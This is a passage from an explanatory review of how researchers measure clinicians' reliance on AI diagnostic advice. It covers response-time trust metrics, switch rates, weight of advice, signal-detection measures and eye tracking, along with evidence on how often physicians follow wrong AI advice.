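The eight cases and two kinds of explanation make 16 groups of physicians who received wrong advice. Across these groups, the average time spent on the advice has almost no correlation with the share who made the right diagnosis (about 0.07). This is weak evidence, because the groups are small and averages can hide what individuals did, but it doesn't support the idea that physicians used the extra time to check the advice successfully.

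### The weight of very fast answers

Suppose two physicians each accept the advice after 25 seconds. Both score 4, so their average is 4. Two other physicians accept it after 5 and 45 seconds. They score 20 and 2.2, an average of 11.1. Each pair accepted all the advice and spent 50 seconds in total, yet the second pair appears to have nearly three times as much simple trust.

This happens because the metric divides by time, so a difference of a few seconds changes the score more for fast answers than for slow ones. Going from 45 seconds to 40 adds 0.3 to the score of a physician who accepts the advice, while going from 10 seconds to 5 adds 10. A physician who clicks "accept" after one second scores 100, as much as the combined score of 25 physicians who each accept after 25 seconds. She may have trusted the program completely or just wanted to finish the survey. The attention checks should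 have caught some careless clicking, but the researchers mention no minimum response time in the main text.

An average near zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from either snap decisions or careful ones. A physician who accepts one piece of advice in five seconds and rejects the next in five seconds scores +20 and −20, which average to zero. A physician who deliberates for several minutes over every case also averages close to zero.

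When physicians decide slowly, their score barely depends on whether they accept or reject the advice. A physician who accepts wrong advice after 100 seconds scores +1, and one who rejects it after 100 seconds scores −1. Their scores differ by only two points, even though their patients receive different diagnoses. Accepting advice in 5 seconds rather than 20 changes the score by 15 points without changing the diagnosis.

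When the researchers analysed time by itself, they used its logarithm, which limits the influence of extreme values. They analysed simple trust with an ordinary linear model, which doesn't limit that influence. Repeating the analysis without the fastest answers, or with a version of the metric that doesn't divide by raw seconds, would show whether the result holds.

### What response times can reveal

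Psychologists have argued for years about whether a fast response shows that somebody did not deliberate. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, criticised researchers for inferring that a choice was intuitive because it was fast. Even if intuitive choices are fast, a choice may also be fast simply because it was easy.

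In one experiment by Krajbich and colleagues, 25 people each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with somebody else. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones about 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other. The options made selfishness attractive more often, and people chose it 64 percent of the time, so the difference in speed didn't show that selfishness comes naturally and generosity takes thought. In another experiment, on contributions to a shared fund, the researchers could reproduce, remove or reverse a link between speed and generosity by changing how much the contributions paid out.

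Diagnoses also differ in difficulty. With correct advice and a comparison image, physicians spent an average of 13 seconds on the advice for the normal X-ray and 27 seconds on the advice for the broken rib. A physician who accepted both at these speeds would score 7.5 on the first and 3.6 on the second, probably because she found the normal X-ray easier, not because she trusted the program twice as much about it.

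Both groups read the same eight X-rays, so differences between the cases can't explain why boxes raised the score. But a box can make a case easier. It might show the physician a hernia behind the heart that she had missed, and she might then agree at once because she can now see it, in which case her quick agreement would be well founded.

Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) replied in *Rethinking fast and slow* that response times remain useful if experimenters create a conflict and measure whether people slow down. The paper describes an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic in which people guessed somebody's profession. Sometimes a personal description suggested one profession while the numbers strongly favoured another. People who went with the description took about five seconds longer when the numbers contradicted it, so they had apparently noticed the conflict.

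The chest X-ray experiment contains a similar test, because the researchers randomly chose which advice was wrong. A physician who compares wrong advice with the X-ray should often notice a mismatch, which should slow her down. Yet on average physicians spent less than a second longer on wrong advice than on correct advice, whichever explanation they saw.

This is better evidence that physicians missed the conflict than a high simple trust score is, because it compares physicians who saw the same kind of explanation and had about the same amount to read. It isn't conclusive, because physicians who had already made the right diagnosis may have rejected wrong advice immediately, which would lower the average time and could hide a delay among the others. The wrong advice was also believable, so a physician could have looked closely at the X-ray and found nothing to object to. The delay was small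 with both kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that boxes led to less checking than comparison images.

### Slow agreement

Slow agreement doesn't reliably show that a physician checked the advice, either. The physicians took part online, unobserved. A physician whose phone rings just after the advice appears might talk for a minute, then return and accept the advice without looking at it again. She would score less than 2, as if she had weighed the advice carefully.

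Even people who take extra time may not use it to check the advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 members of the public to diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first on their own and then with AI advice. This showed when they had initially disagreed with the AI. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, with the odds about tripling for each additional standard deviation of time. But they were also less likely to accept the AI's advice when it was right and they were wrong. They seem to have been more attached to their own answers, right or wrong.

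A second group read that the disease was life-threatening and had a larger bonus to lose. This group took longer to decide with AI advice and followed wrong advice more often. Johnson concludes that people under higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The estimates support the slightly weaker conclusion that high stakes removed almost exactly the benefit of extra time, so longer deliberation made people neither better nor worse at resisting wrong advice. The participants were not physicians and were assessing creatures rather than patients, but the experiment shows that deliberation time can mean different things under different conditions.

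In some tasks, researchers read slowness as a sign of trust. Kohn and colleagues distinguish the time people take to decide on a recommendation from the time they take to respond to an event, such as an alarm, in a task they have left to a machine. Faster decisions on recommendations suggest more trust. A slow response to an alarm can mean that someone trusted the machine so much that they weren't ready to step in, although the evidence for this is mixed.

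### Speed and intention

The researchers describe simple trust as how quickly physicians align with advice, and they cite the philosophers Ferrario and colleagues, who instead define it by a plan not to check. Under that definition, a physician who always looks back at the image, even for two seconds, does not simply trust the program. Someone who reads slowly can still simply trust it if she never looks back.

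The philosophical definition and the metric also cover different periods. The definition concerns what X plans to do once she decides to trust Y. The metric covers the time before the physician commits to an answer, which may include the checks that persuade her she can stop checking.

Negative scores are even harder to fit into the definition. A physician who rejects the advice is not relying on it, so she has no simple trust in it on that occasion, however long she takes. Yet the metric gives her −20 if she rejects it in 5 seconds and −2 if she takes 50. These scores may be useful for recording how quickly people reject advice, but they can't measure unverified reliance. Ferrario's later account of trust as efficient reliance is a closer match for the positive scores, though time in seconds is only a rough proxy for monitoring.

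### The case for the metric

The metric has an advantage over asking physicians what they think of a program, because it records what they do, and their ratings did not reveal any effect of the boxes.

Counting how often physicians agree with the advice is not enough either, because it treats acceptance after four seconds the same as acceptance after two minutes. A physician who accepts after four seconds has had very little time to reopen the image and compare it with the findings, which she could have done in two minutes. Provided that the physician had not already made up her mind, the metric is most convincing when times are extremely short, because nobody can check much in a second or two.

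Kohn and colleagues list decision time among nine kinds of behaviour that researchers have used to measure trust in machines, and they regard faster decisions as a sign of greater trust. But they list verification separately, and they warn that people may go along with a machine because they are overworked. They advise researchers to confirm that a behavioural measure rises and falls with other measures of trust. In the chest X-ray experiment, changing the kind of explanation raised simple trust but left the physicians' ratings about the same. The metric may have measured a kind of trust that physicians could not report, or something other than trust, such as ease of reading.

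Random assignment makes the metric safer for comparing explanations than for comparing people. Some physicians read faster than others, and random assignment spreads them across both groups. A hospital that used the metric to find out which of its own physicians were too trusting would not have this protection. A radiologist with 20 years of experience might get a high score because she is quick and usually right. According to an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, researchers often use reaction times to infer how well a person performs a mental function that they can't observe, which exposes them to this problem, known as reverse inference.

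### Data that would help

The simplest improvement, which needs no new experiment, would be to report agreement with wrong advice and time spent on it separately, alongside the combined score. Readers could then see whether boxes made physicians follow wrong advice more often or only made them faster. The researchers have made their data public, so others may be able to do this too.

A new experiment could ask physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the advice. This would distinguish radiologists who already had the answer from those who accepted the program's advice without checking it, although committing to an answer first might itself change how physicians treat the advice. The experiment could also measure how long physicians take to read each kind of explanation when they have no decision to make. If comparison images took four seconds longer to read, a difference in trust would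 explain little of the difference in decision time.

Researchers could also record whether physicians go back to the image after seeing the advice. The website in the 2024 experiment already timed how long each physician spent in the image viewer on each case, and the researchers adjusted for this total in their analysis as a measure of engagement. By their description, the total would include both the first look at the X-ray and any later return to it. The time a physician spends viewing the image before the advice shows how thoroughly she formed her own opinion, while she may look again afterwards to check the program. If boxes led physicians to return to the viewer less, adjusting for the total could hide part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

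Time is more informative when combined with such traces. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI advice for choosing job applicants, measured checking by the time people spent on pages, their clicks and the number of pages they visited. People who checked less by these measures chose fewer of the right applicants. But telling people about errors in the system increased checking on only some of the measures, and their choices were not objectively better.

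Clicks on the viewer button would also be an imperfect measure of checking, because the X-ray appeared beside the advice too and a physician could check it there without clicking. People can also look at the right information without taking it in. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes earlier findings in which people followed wrong advice even though they had opened enough information to discover that it was wrong. If a physician reopened the X-ray and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, the click record would show that the check had failed, not that it was missing, a distinction the simple trust metric can't make.

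## How else can reliance without checking be measured?

Researchers can ask clinicians how much they trust a program, compare their decisions before and after its advice, or record whether they go back to the evidence. Only the last method measures checking directly, and it doesn't show whether the checking did any good. Comparing decisions shows how much the advice helped or harmed, but a clinician who checked badly can get the same results as one who never checked. Questionnaires are the easiest method to use but provide the least information about what clinicians do.

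### Asking clinicians

A typical trust questionnaire asks people to rate a dozen or so statements about a system, and researchers combine the ratings into a score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that this score measures an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, and that the two are linked only probabilistically. A physician may trust a program but overrule it because she is confident in her own reading, or distrust it but follow it because she has many patients waiting. In an older experiment that Scharowski and colleagues cite, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

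Even when self-reported reliance is linked to behavior, the link can be fairly weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Their answers therefore accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in that behavior. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, so the answers did carry some information about checking.

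An explanation can also change people's behaviour without changing their questionnaire scores. *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) reports an online experiment in which 380 people made pricing decisions with AI advice. Explanations moved their decisions closer to the advice in some tasks, but their questionnaire answers stayed about the same. Similarly, in the chest X-ray experiment, boxes changed the physicians' accuracy but not their ratings.

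Trust scores are also hard to interpret. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) ask what a 5 on a seven-point scale means, and whether the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Their co-author Ferrario helped define simple trust. The group suggests that a model relating trust to monitoring and stakes could give the scores meaning, but in 2022 they knew of no experiment on human–AI interaction that had used one.

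The definition of simple trust concerns a plan, so a questionnaire would come closer to measuring it by asking about plans, with a question such as "Will you look at the X-ray again before you accept this?" But physicians know they are supposed to check, so some would probably say yes and then not do it.

### One physician, 100 cases

Most other measures compare a clinician's first judgment, the AI's advice and her final decision. Suppose Anna, a physician, reads 100 chest X-rays to decide whether each patient has pneumonia. For each X-ray, she writes down her own answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final answer. Her first answer is right on 70 of the X-rays, and the AI's is right on 75.

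| | AI right (75 cases) | AI wrong (25 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna right at first (70)** | 54, and she keeps all of them | 16, of which she keeps 10 and gives up 6 |
| **Anna wrong at first (30)** | 21, of which she corrects 14 | 9, and she corrects none |

Anna finishes with 78 right answers, which is more than she or the AI got alone. With the AI's advice she corrected 14 errors, but she also gave six patients a wrong diagnosis after first finding the right one. In another nine cases she and the AI made the same mistake, so the advice gave her no reason to look again.

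In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Final accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of them. To see what this measure misses, suppose that four colleagues read the same X-rays as Anna, start with the same 70 right answers, and get the same advice.

| | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Final accuracy | Final agreement with the AI | Switch rate |
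|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 14 of 21 | 6 of 16 | 78% | 83% | 54% |
| **Ben** | 8 of 21 | 0 of 16 | 78% | 71% | 22% |
| **Clara** | 21 of 21 | 13 of 16 | 78% | 97% | 92% |
| **David** | 6 of 21 | 14 of 16 | 62% | 83% | 54% |
| **Emma** | 21 of 21 | 16 of 16 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Anna, Ben and Clara are equally accurate, but Ben never changes a right answer because of the AI's advice, while Clara changes 13. If the AI became less accurate next year after the hospital bought a new scanner, Clara's patients would suffer much more than Ben's.

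The *agreement rate* is the share of final decisions that match the advice. Anna's is 83 percent, but she already agreed with the AI on 63 cases before she saw its advice. Counting only the cases where the advice is wrong gives a measure of overreliance. Anna's final decisions match 15 of 25 wrong answers, but she had made nine of those 15 mistakes before seeing the advice. The chest X-ray experiment recorded no first judgments, so it can't distinguish following the advice from reaching the same answer independently either.

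The *switch rate* leaves out cases in which the clinician agreed with the AI from the start. Anna disagreed with the AI 37 times and switched to its answer in 20 of those cases, or 54 percent. David has the same switch rate and agreement rate as Anna, but 14 of his 20 switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so he would have done better without the AI.

Emma accepts everything and is still more accurate than she was alone. Her figures can't settle whether she ever checked.

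### Moving part of the way

For numerical decisions, such as a dose, a clinician can move part of the way towards the advice. The *weight of advice* measures how far:

*weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)*

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40 percent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI says 60 percent, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI averaged 0.54.

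In a yes-or-no decision such as Anna's, each score can only be 0 or 1, so her average over the 37 disagreements equals the switch rate. The measure also doesn't account for whether the advice was good. The pathologist's move from 40 to 50 percent gets the same score whether the true share of tumour cells was 60 percent, in which case she halved her error, or 40 percent, in which case her first estimate was correct.

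Like the simple trust metric, the weight of advice divides by a number that can be very small. A pathologist who first says 58, sees 60 and settles on 62 has a weight of advice of 2, the largest of the examples so far, although she changed her estimate by only four points. If her first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. Researchers often clip scores to the range from 0 to 1, which, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, can hide how strongly the advice influenced people.

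The timing of the first judgment also affects the measurement. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. The break makes it harder for the experts to remember their earlier answers. But an expert's estimates vary between rounds, so if a pathologist's second estimate would have been closer to the AI's even without advice, the change can be mistaken for an effect of the advice. A third round without AI would show how much of the change is ordinary inconsistency.

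### Counting the harm and the help

Negative consultations are the most direct count of harm, and Rosbach and colleagues use them as their measure of automation bias. Anna has six. Whether that is a lot depends on what one divides by:

- 6 percent of all 100 cases
- 9 percent of the 70 cases she had right
- 24 percent of the 25 cases with wrong advice
- 38 percent of the 16 cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong

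Only the last figure measures how well Anna resists wrong advice when she knows better. The first depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, so a hospital could lower it by buying a more accurate program, even if its physicians accepted wrong advice more often when they saw it. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of about 7 percent, but such a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which cases it is a share of.

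A count of negative consultations also leaves out the 14 errors that Anna corrected. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed reporting the help and the harm as two separate shares. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of the clinician's errors that she corrects when the AI gives her the right answer, and *relative self-reliance* is the share of her right first judgments that she keeps when the AI contradicts them. Anna scores 67 percent on the first (14 of 21) and 63 percent on the second (10 of 16). Emma scores 100 percent and 0 percent, and a physician who never changed his mind would score the reverse. About half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use these measures.

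Measuring separately how often people correct their own errors and how often they keep right answers is more awkward than using a single score, but an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led people to correct more of their own errors than explanations that only listed features. People who saw examples were also worse at keeping right answers than people who saw no explanation, so a single score could have shown no change.

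If an AI is usually right, a combined score can also rise simply because people agree with the AI a little more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38 percent) as without them (40 percent), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

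The main practical problem with the Schemmer measures is that they use so few cases. Anna read 100 X-rays, but her relative self-reliance depends on only 16 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 39 to 82 percent, which is too wide to tell whether she usually gives in to wrong advice. Researchers can pool many physicians to get a reliable average, but assessing Anna herself would take several hundred X-rays.

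### Good judgment or general readiness?

Two physicians can reject the same amount of wrong advice for different reasons, one because she recognises it as wrong and the other because he rejects nearly all advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes these two cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Beyond AI advice* to cases where the AI contradicts a person's first answer. The *hit rate* is how often the person then follows correct advice, and the *false alarm rate* is how often the person follows wrong advice. Anna's hit rate is 67 percent and her false alarm rate is 38 percent.

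These are the Schemmer measures in another form, since the false alarm rate is just 100 percent minus relative self-reliance. The theory adds a way to combine them. It converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, written *z*, and calculates two quantities:

*discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

For Anna, the two positions are 0.43 and −0.32, so her discrimination is 0.75. Zero would mean that she follows wrong advice as readily as right advice. Her response bias is about −0.06, which is close to neutral. A negative value means she is generally ready to accept advice, and a positive value means she is generally reluctant.

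Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. When the AI correctly disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34 percent of the time. When it wrongly disagreed, they kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a discrimination of roughly 0.4 and a response bias of roughly 0.6. People in these datasets were worse than Anna at telling good advice from bad and much more reluctant to take advice.

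If Anna behaved like them, she would correct about 7 errors instead of 14 and lose about 3 right answers instead of 6. Her accuracy would fall from 78 to 74 percent, but a hospital that tracked only negative consultations would record an improvement because those would fall by half.

The distinction is useful for judging attempts to make clinicians more careful. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" might only make Anna more reluctant to accept any advice, right or wrong, while a check that works should improve her discrimination. But discrimination doesn't measure how much she checks. Anna may reject a wrong answer because she remembers the X-ray well, without looking at it again, and a colleague who studies every image closely may still miss the error.

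### The framework by Campagner and colleagues

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues bring many of these measures together in *Under what influence* (2026). They sort every case by whether the first judgment, the advice and the final decision were right, which gives eight patterns. Anna's 14 corrections follow the pattern wrong, right, right. Her 6 negative consultations follow the pattern right, wrong, wrong, which they call "detrimental over-reliance". (They call the 14 corrections "beneficial over-reliance", a confusing name for taking good advice.)

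They use the counts to calculate measures of agreement, reliance and influence. They define influence as the advice's power to change a clinician's mind, or at least her confidence. Their *influence index* is the clinician's agreement with the AI in her final decisions minus her agreement in her first judgments, with both corrected for chance matches. Before the chance correction, Anna's agreement with the AI rises from 63 to 83 percent.

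Campagner and colleagues measure automation bias by dividing the odds of being misled by wrong advice by the odds of resisting it. Anna's ratio is (6 ÷ 94) ÷ (10 ÷ 90), or 0.57. They treat a ratio near or below 1 as no significant sign of automation bias, and Anna's is below 1 even though she gave up more than a third of the right answers that the AI challenged. This threshold is lenient, because a physician reaches 1 only if she is misled as often as she resists. Campagner and colleagues prefer this ratio to relative self-reliance partly because it uses the whole sample, but simply dividing 6 by 10 gives 0.6 for Anna, so the other 84 cases barely change the result.

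Their measure of appropriate reliance is more original. It counts Anna's 14 corrections and the 10 right answers she defended. It also counts cases in which she and the AI agreed from the start, if her confidence then rose when both were right or fell when both were wrong. Switch rates miss this effect of advice, which can make a physician surer of a correct diagnosis without changing it. But the score depends heavily on confidence ratings. Anna's score could be anywhere from 24 to 87 percent, while by the ordinary definition she relied appropriately in 78 percent of cases. And if a pneumonia is so obvious that she is certain of it at once, her confidence can't rise, and the case counts against her.

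The framework is most useful for comparing groups. Campagner and colleagues applied it to four medical experiments, including one where 12 radiologists read 120 knee MRI scans and another where 7 orthopaedists read 12 spinal X-rays. Final agreement with the AI was almost identical, at 71 and 72 percent. But the radiologists changed their answer to match the AI's in only 3 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent for the orthopaedists. Judged by agreement alone, the two groups would have seemed equally reliant.

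The exact values warrant some caution. The X-ray result comes from just 84 decisions. In the MRI experiment, the published influence index is zero overall but between 0.03 and 0.18 in every subgroup, and these figures are hard to reconcile. The framework also can't show whether the radiologists who rarely changed their minds studied the AI's advice carefully or ignored it.

### Traces of checking

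Software can record some of what a clinician does between seeing the advice and deciding, such as opening the blood test behind a recommended dose or scrolling back through a scan. A simple measure would be the share of accepted advice for which the clinician opened any source first.

Logs are much more informative when combined with outcomes. Suppose they show that Anna went back to the X-ray in 40 of her 100 cases, including 4 of the 6 in which she gave up a right answer. In those four, she looked again and still followed the AI, so requiring her to reopen every image could have prevented at most the other two errors. To avoid the four, she would need something better to check against, such as an earlier film or a second reader.

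Eye tracking can record glances that click logs miss. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used it in a simulated intensive care room at Imperial College London. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore glasses with three cameras, one filming the scene in front of them and two filming their eyes.

Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She examined a mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and told a nurse (played by an experimenter) what doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure to give over the next hour. A large screen then showed doses that supposedly came from an AI, and she could keep or change her prescription. The recommended doses were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

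The screen showed four explanations with every recommendation: how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the dose's predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data, and the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. They made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on it, compared with 704 when the advice was safe (P = 0.002). They made an average of 94 fixations on each explanation with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues overstate slightly when they conclude that the recommendation itself drew almost all of the extra attention. If the averages are per explanation, as they seem to be, the four explanations together account for about 76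 of the 258 extra fixations, and the researchers acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference of this kind.

The explanations were also worded identically for safe and unsafe advice. A physician who studied them closely would not have found the mistake there, so the experiment is not a fair test of whether a good explanation can expose bad advice.

In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings didn't correlate with how much they looked at each explanation. The study also found no strong relation between the number of fixations and the weight of advice, which measures how much the physicians followed it.

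A second paper on the same experiment, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), covers all 38 physicians, including those whose eyes the glasses failed to track. The physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. But they did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the physicians showed no outward wish to investigate why the AI might be wrong.

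A simpler explanation is that physicians could have compared the AI's dose with their own in their heads and rejected it without looking at anything else. Each had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, and the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. If so, the gaze data did not capture the most effective check in the experiment, and a researcher who counted glances would have wrongly concluded that physicians with good judgment had failed to check the advice.

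The physicians did check in another way. When asked whether they wanted a second opinion or a more senior colleague's help, they said yes in 57 percent of cases after unsafe advice and 36 percent after safe advice. A real ward wouldn't ask them this every time, but it could count how often they request either.

### What each measure needs

Reliance without checking is easier to measure in laboratories than in hospitals. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 record a first judgment, but 20 use lay people instead of professionals. A hospital seldom has its clinicians' first judgments in writing and may not learn the right diagnosis for weeks, if ever. It could record first judgments by having the software withhold its advice until the clinician has entered a reading. It could get the right diagnoses from biopsies and follow-up visits, but these cover only some patients,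 mostly those somebody was already worried about.

| Measure | First judgment needed? | Right answer needed? | Logs or sensors needed? | Usable in routine care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust questionnaire** | No | No | No | Yes, but a weak guide to behaviour |
| **Simple trust metric** | No | No | Timer | Yes, for comparing displays more than people |
| **Agreement rate** | No | No | No | Yes |
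| **Switch rate** | Yes | No | No | If clinicians record a reading before the advice |
| **Weight of advice** | Yes | No | No | The same, for doses and other numbers |
| **Negative consultations** | Yes | Yes | No | Only in cases with a confirmed diagnosis |
| **The two Schemmer measures** | Yes | Yes | No | The same, with many cases |
| **Discrimination and response bias** | Yes | Yes | No | The same, with many cases |
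| **Campagner framework** | Yes | Yes, for most of it | No, but confidence ratings for part of it | Mainly for research |
| **Opening sources, returning to the image** | No | No | Software logs | Yes |
| **Eye movements** | No | No | Eye tracker | Not with current glasses |

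## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice?

In experiments, physicians accept roughly half of the wrong advice they get, though the share varies widely with their expertise and the difficulty of the case. Some of them would have made the same mistake without the advice. In the best-known estimate, wrong computer advice raised the share of wrong decisions from 42 percent, among clinicians who got no advice, to 54 percent. Clinicians also reject much correct advice, which can cause more errors than following wrong advice does.

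### Advice from a machine or a colleague

The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues is a better guide than the 2024 one to the effect of wrong advice alone, because it included no boxes or comparison images. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine read the same eight X-rays, two of which came with wrong advice. Each participant was randomly assigned to read that the advice came from either an AI called CHEST-AI or Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist.

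Labeling the advice as coming from an AI or from a colleague had no detectable effect on physicians' accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it just as much. Because physicians deferred to a supposed colleague as readily as to an AI, the experiment is better evidence of deference to advice in general than of automation bias.

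Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate after wrong advice than after correct advice, and the other physicians were 38 points less accurate. As in the 2024 study, nobody read an X-ray without advice, so these gaps combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice.

About 28 percent of radiologists and 42 percent of the others followed both pieces of wrong advice, while 28 percent and 17 percent, respectively, rejected both. These figures imply that radiologists accepted about 50 percent of the wrong advice and the others about 62 percent. In the 2024 experiment, physicians reached the right diagnosis on the same X-rays in only 25 percent of readings with wrong advice. However, the 2021 experiment counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct answer, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong. The 2024 experiment did not, so the difference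 in results should not be attributed to the boxes and comparison images.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who followed both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible", but two pieces are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had a 50 percent chance of following each piece, about 25 percent would follow both by luck. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who followed both.

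### Where the 26 percent comes from

Articles on automation bias often repeat that wrong advice from clinical decision support raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. The figure comes from a systematic review in Goddard's doctoral thesis, in which she pooled four studies published between 1995 and 2009. Rosbach and colleagues cite a later review, from 2017, for it.

In three of the studies, clinicians interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's wrong interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for mistakes in drug orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten, which hardly tests the effect of advice. Clinicians made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54 percent) with the computer's output and in 172 of 407 (42 percent) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval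 1.11 to 1.44). Leaving out the nurses barely changes the raw percentages.

The 26 percent is a relative increase, equal to about 12 percentage points in absolute terms. On an easier task, where clinicians rarely err alone, the same 12 points would be a much larger relative increase. The figure also describes decades-old computer programs, so it should not serve as a general estimate for AI. But the comparison with unaided clinicians isolates the harm from wrong advice, which the 2021 X-ray experiment could not do. In one of the ECG studies, 17 of the 56 residents who saw the wrong interpretation recommended urgently reopening the patient's blocked arteries, compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see it.

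Wrong advice did more harm in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study in which general practitioners judged skin lesions before and after they saw fictitious AI advice. Wrong advice lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29, but the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, physicians were less confident when their final diagnosis was wrong. The two results are compatible, because a physician who gets wrong advice can be less confident than she would be with correct advice but more confident than she was before getting any.

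### Experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, using the standard BI-RADS scale. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

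In a smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, with and without AI. The table shows the mammography results and the readings of brain scans on which the AI falsely reported an aneurysm.

| Readers | Mammogram rated correctly, correct suggestion | Mammogram rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scan rated normal, no AI | Brain scan rated normal, false AI finding |
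|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. Like the 2021 X-ray experiment, the mammogram experiment compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so the drop from 82.3 to 45.5 percent overstates the harm. The brain scan experiment included unaided readings, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and one unusually careful reader could account for much of the difference.

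Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow AI suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that their average bias score for these errors was 4, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. In a clinic, such errors would tend to cause unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

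Software advice can lead skilled readers to miss more cancers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an analysis of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. The drop may have been larger for the best readers because they would have found more cancers without the software, and so had more to miss.

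### Time pressure and difficult cases

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without AI, and gave them only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for a kind of genetic test. The AI was a real program that was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

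Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (7 percent) were negative consultations. Rosbach and colleagues note that this share falls within the 6 to 11 percent range found in earlier medical studies, but the agreement means little because the AIs may have erred at different rates.

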